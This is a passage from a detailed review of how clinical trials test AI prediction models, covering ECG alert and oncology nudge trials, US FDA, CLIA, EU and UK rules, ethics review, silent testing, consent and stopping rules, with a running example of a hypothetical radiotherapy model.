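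The size of the effect is surprising, though. If the whole reduction of 0.7 percentage points came from the 10% of patients above the threshold, their mortality fell by about 7 points, or one death avoided for every 14 patients flagged. Some of them would have received intensive care anyway, so the benefit to those whose care changed must have been even larger. Deaths from heart disease among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, probably from about 19 deaths to two. Lin and colleagues say it is not yet clear how the alert reduced deaths. Many of these researchers could profit from sales of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

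Because the trial randomised individual patients, the same physicians could have patients in both groups. If these physicians became more alert to risk in all their patients, the trial underestimated the benefit. If intensive care beds were scarce and flagged patients got beds that control patients would otherwise have had, the trial overestimated the benefit, because extra deaths in the control group would have offset some of the lives saved. Randomising whole hospitals would avoid both problems, but would require far more than the trial's two hospitals.

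Other ECG trials have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, found no other randomised trial that reported a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested software that screens hospital inpatients for a weakly pumping heart. A warning would normally lead to an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, but 17.1% of patients had one with the software and 17.3% without it. Deaths did not differ significantly either (4.3% and 4.5%). These results do not contradict those for the mortality alert, because the software's output was different and did not lead to more scans.

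An alert can speed up the next step in care when that step is obvious and urgent. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial with 43,234 patients in which software checked for signs of a major heart attack. For emergency patients, the median time from arrival to the procedure that reopens the blocked artery fell from 96 to 82 minutes.

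### Predictions that prompt a conversation

In a serious illness conversation, a clinician asks patients how they understand their illness and what matters most to them. Most people with cancer die without one on record, partly because oncologists tend to be too optimistic about survival. Manz, Parikh and colleagues tried to make these conversations more common at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (2020).

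A model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every week, clinicians received an email comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues', and a list of up to six patients due the following week whose risk was 10% or more. They also received a text reminder on the morning of each of these appointments, unless they had opted out. In this stepped-wedge design, the clinics started in random order, two groups every four weeks, until all had joined. Before a clinic started, its clinicians received the weekly comparison but no patient list or text reminders. The model also ran during that time without showing clinicians its estimates, so the researchers could compare high-risk patients before and after.

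The share of appointments with high-risk patients that led to a serious illness conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2%. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 40-week results for 20,506 patients, in which the share was still high, at 13.5% compared with 3.4% before. Among patients the model had not flagged, the share rose from 0.9% to 3.0%, which was useful because the model had not flagged 44% of the patients who died.

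The reminders probably account for much of the increase. When Parikh and colleagues showed oncologists a survival prediction with no reminder, almost none of their recommendations changed. Manz and colleagues acknowledge that their trial cannot separate the effect of the prediction from that of the emails and texts. *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* is the protocol for a later trial that compares reminders to clinicians, messages to patients, both, and neither. Because a model selects all of the roughly 5,500 patients, this trial can show which reminders work but not whether the model is needed to select patients.

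The effect on treatment is less certain. Among patients who died, the share who had chemotherapy or a similar drug in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Those figures correspond to about 30% lower odds, but after adjustment for clinic and period the odds were 75% lower. The result is fragile because it depends so much on the adjustment, especially as only 24 patients in the control period had such treatment. From week 17 every clinic was receiving the reminders, so no clinics without them remained for comparison. Admission to intensive care, use of hospices and death in hospital did not change significantly.

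Treatment in the last two weeks of life is also an awkward measure for judging a prognostic model, because it counts only patients who died. The figure falls when doctors avoid chemotherapy that cannot help a dying patient. It might also fall when they stop chemotherapy that would have kept a patient alive for several more months, since the patient would then die without recent treatment. Comparing survival among all high-risk patients, including those who lived, would help to distinguish these two cases.

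### Decisions, treatment and outcomes

A model's output must change a decision, and then treatment, before it can affect most outcomes. The table shows how far along this sequence each trial found a change.

| Trial | Decisions or treatment | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| PROFILE | Chance chose the treatment; doctors did not see the test result | Early treatment helped both classes about equally |
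| PETRUSHKA | Different antidepressants; fewer patients stopped by eight weeks | Better self-rated symptoms at 24 weeks; no significant difference in blinded ratings |
| ECG mortality alert | More intensive care for high-risk patients | 90-day deaths 3.6% instead of 4.3% |
| ECG alert for a weak heart | No change in echocardiograms | No significant difference in deaths |
| Conversation reminders | About four times as many conversations; possibly less late chemotherapy | Mood and quality of life not measured |

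Only the ECG mortality alert improved an outcome as clear as survival, and it left the treatment decision entirely to the physician. Both the alert and the conversation reminders prompted extra care, so a wrong prediction leads to an unnecessary check or an early conversation, which usually does little harm. In the radiotherapy example, a wrong prediction can deprive a patient of a useful treatment, so these trials provide little evidence that it is safe to withhold care based on a prognosis.

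Neither the mortality alert trial nor the conversation trial tested whether a simpler method of choosing which patients to flag would have worked as well as the model. Hospitals already use early warning scores based on measurements such as pulse and blood pressure, and Lin and colleagues found that their model's estimates were correlated with one of these scores. To show how much the AI adds, a trial could send the same number of warnings in two groups, choosing patients by the model in one and by the simple score in the other.

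## When the law treats an output as a medical device or test

A study that shows a model's outputs to doctors may need approval from an ethics committee, a regulator or both. In the United States, the research team has to ask whether the work is human-subjects research, whether the software is a medical device, whether the study is investigating that device, and whether it puts participants at significant risk. The answers depend largely on what people will do with the output, so the same model can fall under different rules in different studies.

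### Human-subjects research and de-identified data

Two sets of US rules protect people in research. The Common Rule covers research that the federal government conducts or funds, and FDA rules cover studies of the products the agency regulates. Some studies fall under both.

Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person with whom researchers interact or whose identifiable private information they use, so the rule does not cover research that uses only de-identified records. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, says that exemptions cover much of the remaining AI research on existing records. The committee is uneasy about this, partly because combining data sets can reveal people's identities. It argues that building a model for use on future patients is like developing a new laboratory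 test and should have the same oversight.

NIH tells its researchers that FDA rules already apply more broadly, because they do not distinguish identifiable from de-identified data. On this reading, a project to predict who will develop a disease needs ethics review even if nobody can identify the people in the data, and even while the model is still being trained.

The FDA's investigational device rules, in eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980), define a subject to include anyone "on whom or on whose specimen" an investigational device is used. If researchers test a new device on leftover blood, the donor is a subject even if the tube has no name on it. NIH treats data like specimens, so it counts running experimental software on a patient's record as using a device on that patient.

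The definition mentions people and specimens but not data, so NIH is extending it by analogy. The analogy is strongest when researchers test a finished model, because they are measuring how well a device works on particular people. It is weaker during training, when there may be no device to test yet. The project's purpose also matters because, under the eCFR's definition, a study is a clinical investigation only if it needs an application to the FDA in advance or the researchers intend its results to support a later one. A university team that trains a model only to publish a paper might meet neither condition.

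FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) lets an ethics committee waive or change the consent requirement when a study poses no more than minimal risk and has appropriate safeguards, so researchers may not have to trace thousands of former patients to ask for consent.

The NIH page calls AI "Super Intelligence", as US federal pages now do under Executive Order 14434, but the new name does not affect whether software is a device. President Trump signed the order on 29 September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, does not require agencies to rewrite earlier regulations, so older documents still say "artificial intelligence".

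### What makes software a device

Software is generally a medical device under US law if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and using it in a trial does not change that. *FDA's evolving regulatory framework for AI use*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives two examples that could qualify: software that assigns participants to treatment groups by disease severity, and software that predicts participants' outcomes, if the predictions inform their treatment.

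The FDA has been less strict about predictions that affect only a trial's statistics. Hogan Lovells describes a drug company's plan to predict how each participant would do on a placebo, so that the trial would need fewer placebo patients. The FDA judged that a wrong prediction would have minor consequences, and accepted the model for an exploratory analysis in a mid-stage trial and possibly for the main analysis in a late-stage one.

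In 2016, Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January 2026, explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
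2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The guidance is not binding, but it shows how the FDA reads the law. The agency's broad definition of images includes pathology slides, and even photographs taken for non-medical purposes if software analyses them for a medical one. The model that predicts cancer survival from a face photograph would therefore be a device if doctors used it in care. Software that reads ECG traces would be one too.

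Whether the radiotherapy model is a device depends partly on who measures the tumour. If radiologists write its size in their reports and the model uses those figures, the model may avoid the restriction on images. If the software measures the tumour on the scans, it is a device. A model that uses the radiologists' figures could still count as a device, because the FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern. Two scans months apart look more like separate measurements, but the agency counts heart-damage blood tests repeated over 24 hours as a pattern and acknowledges a continuum between the two.

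The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the software's inputs, method, underlying data and validation results, so that doctors can review its recommendations independently. The software should also show when an input is missing. The guidance gives two examples of programs that rank treatments using results from a database of clinical studies. The cancer drug program is not a device, because it gives doctors the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a device. In the United States, the antidepressant tool PETRUSHKA would probably be assessed on the same basis.

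Such information might not reveal the main problem with the radiotherapy model. The FDA suggests describing the patients in the data by features such as disease, hospital, sex and ethnicity, but does not mention the treatments they received. A developer could follow these recommendations without telling an oncologist that every past patient had radiotherapy.

### Single recommendations and risk scores

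The FDA accepts a list of treatment options as support for a clinician's judgement, but regards a single specific answer as a directive. In 2022 it also said that software producing a risk score could not qualify for the exclusion, according to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*. Under the more permissive 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. The agency's examples of this enforcement discretion include some risk scores.

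Such software is still legally a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by FDA staff, states that the examples fail the criterion on recommendations. Some law firms are imprecise about this. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes single-recommendation software as potentially "non-device", and McDermott describes it as exempt from the device definition. The distinction matters to developers because the FDA can change its enforcement policy without a change in the law. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) is probably right that the guidance is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

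It is also unclear who decides that only one option is appropriate. For a patient with a predicted survival of 30%, an oncologist could reasonably give radiotherapy or withhold it, depending on how much it would help and how the patient feels about side effects. Software that recommended withholding it would therefore have a weak claim to enforcement discretion, and software that displayed only the survival estimate would have a better one, even if both had the same effect on treatment.

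### How urgency and data change the answer

The FDA pairs most of its examples of enforcement discretion with similar software that it still intends to regulate.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA oversight continues | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of care pathway for chronic low back pain, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon | Choice of care pathway for acute back pain after an injury | The patient may need immediate treatment |
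| Risk of death within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant, from clinical characteristics and published evidence | Risk of death during surgery or in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Staff must act too quickly to review the output |
| The same lung transplant estimate | An estimate that also uses images, genomic data or other data not well accepted for this purpose | The type of data |
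| Risk of future heart disease, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same risk over the next 24 hours | Staff must act too quickly to review the output |

The two back-pain programs do the same job and differ only in urgency. In the transplant example, Faruq and Deoras also cite urgency as the reason for regulating the in-hospital estimate, but near real-time measurements would probably make that software a device anyway. Elsewhere in the guidance, the FDA classes hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen as a pattern, so a program that used such data would still be regulated even if it acted more slowly.

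Urgency alone can also make a program a medical device. For example, a program that searches ordinary patient records for signs of sepsis and sounds an alarm is a device, even though it uses no images or continuous measurements.

Software that uses genomic data is not always a device. If a doctor enters the result of an FDA-authorised test for a lung cancer mutation, a program can list the approved drugs for that result without being a device. A program that recommends drugs based on a file of the patient's genetic variants is a device. Images are treated similarly, since a radiologist's written report counts as medical information but the scan does not. With the test result and the radiologist's report, an authorised test or a person has already interpreted the raw data. That gives some protection against misreading a scan or a gene sequence, but it does not show that a prediction based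 on the result is sound.

### The dispute over automation bias

The FDA says it treats urgent outputs more strictly partly because automation bias increases when people have little time to consider other information. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the agency cites only a 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute, which is weak support for a rule about medical software in 2026.

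The concern has more support than the citation suggests, since doctors have followed wrong outputs in several more recent experiments. There is less evidence that urgency makes this worse, but the FDA's position does not depend on urgency having that effect. Congress required that a clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and someone who has a minute to act cannot do that, however sceptical they are.

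Treating an urgent alert as a device does not ban it, but the developer may need to show the FDA evidence that it works. Providing that evidence takes time, and if the benefit of the ECG mortality alert is real, patients could die because a similar product was delayed. A better criticism is that the FDA pays too little attention to decisions that aren't urgent, since an oncologist may have a week to consider a six-month survival estimate and still have no way to check it.

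### When a device is under investigation

A device becomes investigational when researchers study its safety or effectiveness. Mass General Brigham's *Guidance for Deploying Medical Image-based Software*, an undated draft for the hospital group's researchers, gives the example of software that measures tumours. The software may count as a research tool if it is an established method and the team only needs to know the tumour's size. If the team is studying whether the measurements are accurate, the software is an investigational device, which can be true even if the FDA has already cleared it.

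An unapproved device in such a study may need an investigational device exemption (IDE), which allows researchers to use it without meeting all the rules for products on sale. In December 2025 guidance on data from routine care, the FDA says that analysing existing records generally does not require an IDE. One may be needed if researchers are testing a device's safety and effectiveness and the way they gather data would influence treatment.

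That guidance concerns devices already legally on the market, so it does not directly settle a new model's legal status. Still, the same distinction applies to the radiotherapy model. Running it on old records cannot change anyone's treatment, but showing its predictions to oncologists can.

### What significant risk requires

The investigational device rules have three levels. Studies at the exempt level avoid most of these rules, but the University of Kentucky notes that the FDA's separate rules on consent and ethics review still apply.

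| Level | Typical study | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | A non-invasive diagnostic device whose result doctors confirm by another established method | Ethics review and consent, unless the committee waives consent; no IDE application |
| Nonsignificant risk | A device study that is not exempt and has no potential for serious risk | Ethics committee approval, consent, an "investigational" label, monitoring, records and reports; no IDE application |
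| Significant risk | A device of substantial importance in diagnosis or treatment that could seriously harm participants | Ethics committee approval, consent and FDA approval of an IDE application before the study starts |

The simplest way to qualify for the exemption is silent testing, in which a model runs on current patients but the treating team never sees its outputs. Mass General Brigham's guide gives this as an example because doctors make every diagnosis by the usual methods. The guide also suggests that a study might qualify if it reminds radiologists to use their own judgement. That is much less convincing, because a reminder is not a second diagnostic procedure and a radiologist who has seen a wrong output may still follow it.

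The exemption fits a prognosis even less well. A biopsy can confirm that a shadow on a scan is cancer, but no established test can confirm that a patient will die within six months. A study that shows such predictions to the treating doctors probably does not qualify for the exemption.

The radiotherapy study would then have to be classed as significant or nonsignificant risk. A low prediction could lead an oncologist to withhold radiotherapy that would have kept the patient alive, so the team would probably need FDA approval. The oncologist's final say reduces the risk but does not remove it. If the study used the same predictions only to prompt conversations about patients' wishes, the team could much more easily defend classing it as nonsignificant risk.

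The ethics committee can decide that a study's risk is nonsignificant, but the FDA can overrule it. Whether or not the risk is significant, the sponsor must not promote the device, describe it as safe or effective for the use under study, or charge participants more than it needs to recover its costs.

### When a research laboratory may report a result

Classifying patients by their blood or tissue requires a laboratory to test the specimen, and US law also regulates that testing. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), a laboratory generally needs certification to test human specimens for diagnosis, treatment or health assessment. Research laboratories are exempt only if they do not report patient-specific results for those purposes.

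An uncertified laboratory could report that 12 of 40 trial participants had hyperinflammatory ARDS, but it could not tell a doctor that a particular patient had it to help the doctor choose a drug. For that, the team would need to use a certified laboratory from the start or have one repeat the test before anyone acted on the result, even if an ethics committee had approved the trial.

CLIA regulates the quality of laboratory work. A laboratory that develops its own test must establish, among other things, that its measurements are accurate and repeatable, but it does not have to show that acting on the result helps patients. A certified laboratory could measure the blood markers in the PANTHER trial accurately and still report a class that does not help doctors choose treatment.

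A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs and performs. The FDA long claimed authority over these tests but mostly chose not to enforce it. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have phased in device requirements over four years. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule on 31 March 2025, deciding that the tests are not devices under the law. The FDA restored its earlier regulation in September 2025. Laboratories can therefore offer these tests without FDA authorisation, although CLIA still applies.

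Diagnostic software that companies sell to hospitals is still subject to device law after the ruling. For example, Artera's prostate software has FDA authorisation, but its laboratory test does not.

### European Union rules for studies that influence care

The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on human specimens, including software that interprets them. Under Article 58, stricter rules apply to a study if its test results may influence decisions about patient management or guide treatment. They also apply if researchers take samples by a surgically invasive method solely for the study, or if the study adds other invasive procedures or risks. In any of these cases, the sponsor needs both ethics review and authorisation from the member states where the study takes place.

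The word "may" means that a study showing doctors a patient's sepsis class can fall under these rules even if the protocol leaves every treatment decision to the doctors. Silent testing on leftover blood normally would not, because nobody treating the patient sees the result. Studies of companion diagnostics need the same authorisation, unless they use only leftover samples, in which case a notification is enough.

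Software that uses scans or clinical records, but no specimen results, generally falls under the separate Medical Device Regulation. That regulation has its own rules for clinical investigations, which would apply to the radiotherapy model. It also places software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in at least class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for developers of high-risk AI, including on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. It classes AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs this kind of independent assessment.

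The AI Act exempts AI that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A team that trains the radiotherapy model on old records is clearly within the research exemption. Once oncologists use the predictions to treat patients, research is hardly the model's sole purpose, and the study looks like real-world testing. For medical devices, the Act leaves the rules on such testing to device law. A study can also be exempt from the Act and still need authorisation under the IVDR, because the two laws apply separately.

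The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Its bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Its requirements for high-risk medical devices were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, they did not yet apply in December 2026. The device regulations already did, so they were the main legal constraint on a European study that used outputs in care.

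### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom regulates medical AI mainly through device law. In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software with a medical purpose. Before starting a clinical investigation of a device without a conformity mark, a manufacturer must give the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency at least 60 days' notice, and the agency can object. The same regulations have separate provisions for tests on specimens. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulations instead, so a study with hospitals in Manchester and Belfast may have to satisfy both sets of rules.

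## Ethics review and supervision of a study that feeds outputs into care

Device law determines whether a research team needs a regulator's permission, but an ethics committee still has to judge whether the study should go ahead and on what terms. The MRCT Center's framework for US committees divides the development of a medical model into discovery, translation and deployment, and compares these stages to the three phases of drug trials.

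### Evidence before each stage

In the discovery stage, researchers gather records and build a model. The committee mostly asks where the data came from, whether the patients agreed to this use or the committee can waive consent, and whether anyone could identify the patients. A wrong output cannot yet harm anyone's care. In *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, a talk for research teams at Emory University, Huang (2026) treats errors at this stage as mainly a scientific problem.

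Translation is the stage in which the team tests the model. Before it starts, the team should be able to say what the model is for and show that it performs well enough on old records to justify more work. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how researchers at Duke University's health system then test a model on more recent patients and on patients from community hospitals, and count how many alerts it would produce per shift and how long each would take to check.

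In the deployment stage, the people who treat the participants receive the model's outputs. The MRCT Center reserves this stage for models that researchers have already tested and validated. Under US rules, the full ethics committee must review any study that poses more than minimal risk, meaning more than the risks of daily life or a routine examination. A study that could cause a cancer patient to miss a treatment clearly exceeds that level.

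### Silent testing

The last step before deployment is usually silent testing, in which the treating team does not see the outputs. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out that this shows how often data are missing and how long outputs take to arrive, as well as how accurate they are.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children of a model that used ultrasound images to predict whether infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery or recover without it. On images held back from the original records, the model's AUC was 0.90. When the team then ran it silently on 523 kidney scans from 150 patients, the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. At the chosen cut-off, the model classified every kidney as needing surgery.

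The researchers first suspected age, because the new patients were younger than those in the training data. Adding age and the side of the affected kidney to the model barely helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85, though that figure was probably too high because they had tried several fixes on the same scans. They retrained the model and ran a second silent test on 711 scans from 202 patients, with an AUC of 0.91. Even then, only about one in five of the scans that the model flagged came from a kidney that needed surgery (calculated from the published figures).

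Other silent tests have found smaller losses in performance. *DEPLOYR* reports that the AUCs of 12 models that predict laboratory results were generally several percentage points lower in silent testing than on old records. One reason was that some data in the hospital's archive were not available when a live prediction was needed. The developers recommend basing the final decision to deploy on the silent results.

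Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a system that reads clinic notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of real events found with the share of alarms that are correct; a perfect score is 1. For current side effects, the system's score fell from about 0.92 on old notes to 0.72 in three months of silent use. The researchers call the live performance "robust", which somewhat overstates it.

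A prognosis takes longer to test than a diagnosis. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent test at a London children's hospital, which covered length-of-stay predictions for 1,052 admissions in six months. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes an Amsterdam model that estimates the risk of death or an unplanned hospital admission within two years. Its developers must wait two years for the first complete results, and care may have changed by then. The model's outputs are stored in the electronic patient record, so a committee reviewing a silent test of it should check that the treating doctors cannot open them.

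### The question that would have exposed the harm

If the radiotherapy centre had run a silent test, the model would have passed, because all the patients would still have received radiotherapy and their survival would have matched the predictions. The team could also have answered most of the MRCT Center's questions well, since the records covered all the centre's patients, the model was locked and oncologists made the final decisions. If the oncologists then followed the predictions, 100 of the 1,000 participants would die when radiotherapy would have saved them.

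The committee needed to ask how patients with fast-growing tumours fare without radiotherapy, and how the researchers knew. The equivalent question for other studies is which patients might lose or gain a treatment because of the output, and what evidence there is about how the change will affect them. The MRCT Center has committees ask a similar question, about how outputs might influence clinicians' decisions, but none of its questions is about the treatment past patients received.

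The centre would have had to answer that it did not know, but this need not have ended the research. If experts disagreed about whether these patients should have radiotherapy, the centre could have randomly assigned those who consented to receive it or not. With about 80 patients in each group, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 40% to 20%. If survival did fall that much, about 16 untreated patients would die who would have lived with treatment. That is a serious harm, but a much smaller one than 100 deaths in a study that was not designed to find out whether withholding radiotherapy caused them.

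### What the protocol must settle

Huang advises teams to state who will receive the outputs and whether these could affect a participant's eligibility, monitoring, diagnosis or treatment. Vague wording can hide the large difference between technology that "informs" decisions and technology that "drives" them, a distinction made in an earlier checklist for committees, Eto (2022), *Conducting an Effective IRB Review of Artificial Intelligence Human Subjects Research*. On Eto's definition, a model informs only if the clinician makes and confirms the decision without it. The radiotherapy study would not meet this definition, because the oncologists see the prediction while they are still choosing. Eto also counts it as an intervention when a model flags a risk to a physician who then changes the treatment, so the centre could not describe its study as purely observational.

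The table gives one possible set of rules for the radiotherapy study.

| What to settle | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Who sees the output, and when | Only the treating oncologist, after entering a treatment plan |
| Who reviews it first | A named member of the study team checks that the tumour measurements are complete and belong to the right patient |
| What happens in a disagreement | The original plan stands unless the oncologist records a reason for changing it, and a second oncologist who has not seen the prediction agrees |
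| Which treatments may change | The prediction may prompt a conversation or extra support, but is not grounds for withholding radiotherapy |
| Which model | One named version with a fixed cut-off |

The fourth rule gives the most protection because the others rely on the oncologists' judgement, and the oncologists have no more information about patients who go without radiotherapy than the model does. The fourth rule would prevent the 100 deaths even if every oncologist trusted every prediction, as long as they followed it. But the study would not show how the predictions affect the use of radiotherapy, which may be what the centre most wants to know.

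### When an updated model needs new review

US researchers generally need their ethics committee's approval before they change an approved study, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to participants. Whether a model update counts as a change to the study depends partly on the protocol. Replacing a model version or cut-off specified in the protocol is plainly an amendment, but a team might think it can substitute a new version without asking if the protocol specifies only "an AI model".

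An adaptive model, which keeps learning during the study, would need constant amendments under that rule. The MRCT Center suggests that the team and the committee agree in advance on limits to the model's changes and on which results would trigger a new review or a return to an earlier version. It recommends a new review whenever the risk to participants changes.

A locked model can still produce unstable outputs. In the Toronto test, a change of file format made an unchanged model's outputs useless. For language models, Huang also asks teams to report changes to the instructions, the documents the model can retrieve and the tools it can use.

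It is safer to base the decision about new ethics review on whether the model's outputs or their use will change. The team can run the old and new versions on the same stored patient data and count how many patients cross the decision threshold. Suppose an update moves 30 of 1,000 patients from above a 50% threshold to below it, and 30 others the opposite way. The number below the threshold stays the same, and the AUC may barely change, but 60 people could now receive different treatment. A new use for the same outputs also needs review, such as choosing drugs with survival estimates that the team first used to prompt conversations.

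Model updates also complicate the analysis of a trial. If the team replaces the model halfway through, the average result doesn't measure the effect of either version alone, and each half of the trial may have too few patients to evaluate the version it used.

### What participants should be told

Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, examined 114 consent forms from a US trial registry. In 66 (58%), researchers did not disclose the type of AI or its purpose, although they more often described the method in the registry itself. Twenty-one forms mentioned no risks, and only three mentioned operational or technical ones. Only 16 were both reasonably short and readable without advanced education. The forms participants signed may have differed from the public versions, and more than half of the trials were low-risk, so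 the omissions did not always matter much.

Su and colleagues propose that every form should state the type of AI, its role, how independently it works and any departure from standard care. The type is probably the least useful of these. A patient who reads that a study uses a "convolutional neural network" learns nothing about what will happen to them, whereas a departure from standard care could change their decision to take part. For the radiotherapy study as first planned, an honest form might say:

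> A computer program will estimate your chance of being alive in six months. Your oncologist will see the estimate when deciding whether to offer you radiotherapy. Everyone whose records we used to build the program had radiotherapy, so it cannot predict how people like you would do without radiotherapy. If you join the study, you may be less likely to be offered radiotherapy.

Many patients would refuse after reading the last sentence, and a committee might well stop the study at that point. The form should also state whether patients will hear their own estimate and whether they can decline to.

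The MRCT Center raises the possibility that participants need not always be told about AI, for instance when it is a fixed part of an ordinary device that the study does not modify. The public may disagree, since more than 80% of respondents in a US survey cited by Su and colleagues wanted to know whenever AI was used in their care.

The terms of withdrawal also need careful wording. In 30 of the 114 forms, researchers promised to destroy a participant's data after withdrawal, and in 51 they did not say what would happen to it. Deleting a record does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Huang advises teams to explain this limit and not to promise retraining unless they can do it.

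### Returning a result made for research

A team may also obtain a result that it never meant to use in care, such as an output from a silent test. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2021) explains that respect for participants' autonomy does not settle whether to return it, because such respect can mean giving people all the information about themselves or only information clear and meaningful enough to support a real choice.

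Many participants want their results. According to *Returning individual wearable sensor results to participants*, some feel that withholding any information would be unethical. The MRCT Center's *Return of Individual Results* adds that openness builds trust in research. There may also be a duty to warn someone of imminent harm. However, the National Academies' *Returning Individual Research Results to Participants* lists unknown validity and the burden on researchers among the risks of returning results. *Researcher views on returning results from multi-omics data to research participants* also mentions therapeutic misconception, in which participants confuse the aims of research with those of their own care.

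*Lessons learned from longitudinal biomonitoring and birth cohort studies* describes a Canadian study whose ethics board did not allow researchers to return individual results that had no health guidelines, because it thought they would cause more anxiety than benefit. Reporting results has since become more widely accepted as a duty in that field.

However, much of this debate concerns measurements, such as the level of a chemical in the blood. A model's output is an inference from measurements, and it can be wrong even when every measurement is correct. If the Toronto team had returned the results of its first silent test, every family would have heard that their child was likely to need surgery. This is a strong reason not to return raw outputs from an unvalidated model.

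A better approach is to have someone confirm findings before they are returned to participants. Suppose software checks the CT scans of 1,000 participants, ten of whom have lung cancer. If it detects nine of the cancers and gives false alarms for 5% of the other participants, it will flag about 59 people, 50 of whom will not have cancer. A radiologist could promptly review those 59 scans, and only people whose scans still looked suspicious would need to be told.

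An expert group convened by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute in 2010 said researchers should offer participants a genetic result if, among other conditions, it indicates a substantial health risk and an established treatment could change the course of the disease. An unvalidated six-month survival estimate meets neither condition. Waiting for validation has a drawback, because many participants will have died before the study can show whether their estimates were sound. Before participants join, the team should explain that it will not give them the estimates, and why.

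Some researchers add a disclaimer that a result is for research, not clinical care. The disclaimer may be adequate for a step count, but it is unlikely to stop a patient or doctor from acting on a predicted survival of 40%.

### Supervision and rules for stopping

During the study, the team should log the model version, the inputs and output for each patient, when the oncologist saw the output, the treatment plan before and after, the reason for any override, the treatment given and the outcome. The number of overrides is not a good measure of safety. If every oncologist at the radiotherapy centre followed every prediction, the log would show no overrides even though 500 people would lose a useful treatment. The team therefore needs to compare treatment and survival across patient groups, including by age, sex and ethnicity.

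AI may help with the slow work of finding side effects in clinic notes. Gallifant and colleagues tested their own AI system in a randomised experiment, in which 17 research staff took a median of 4.0 minutes per note with it and 7.1 minutes without it. With it, the staff also agreed with each other more often, but they did not grade the severity of side effects significantly more accurately.

Many trials have a safety board, a group of independent clinicians and statisticians who see the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. The MRCT Center asks how researchers will respond to adverse events and falling performance, but does not propose specific stopping rules. A rule based on the AUC would be useless in the radiotherapy study, because the AUC there rises as more patients die.

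The board needs a stopping rule that the team wrote before the study began, because repeated checks produce false alarms. If a board checks the data five times and stops whenever *p* is below 0.05, it has about a 14% chance of stopping a study in which the predictions make no difference. A stricter limit at each check reduces that risk. Suppose a study randomises whether each patient's oncologist sees the prediction, and the board first checks survival when 100 patients with fast tumours in each arm have completed six months. If the oncologists follow every prediction, about 20 patients will be alive in one arm and 40 in the other. Stopping if *p* is below 0.01 would end the study at that check about 70% of the time.

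But survival results come late. Suppose instead that all the oncologists see and follow the predictions, and that the 1,000 participants join at a steady rate over a year. By the time the first participant has been in the study for six months, about 250 patients with fast tumours will already have gone without radiotherapy. About 50 of them will die within six months of joining but would have survived with radiotherapy.

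Treatment records give a much earlier warning. In the first month, about 40 patients with fast tumours would join and none would have radiotherapy, though all of them would have had it before. The protocol could require a pause whenever use of a treatment changes by more than 20 percentage points in any group. The change might not be harmful, but the board could use the pause to ask for evidence about patients who go without the treatment.

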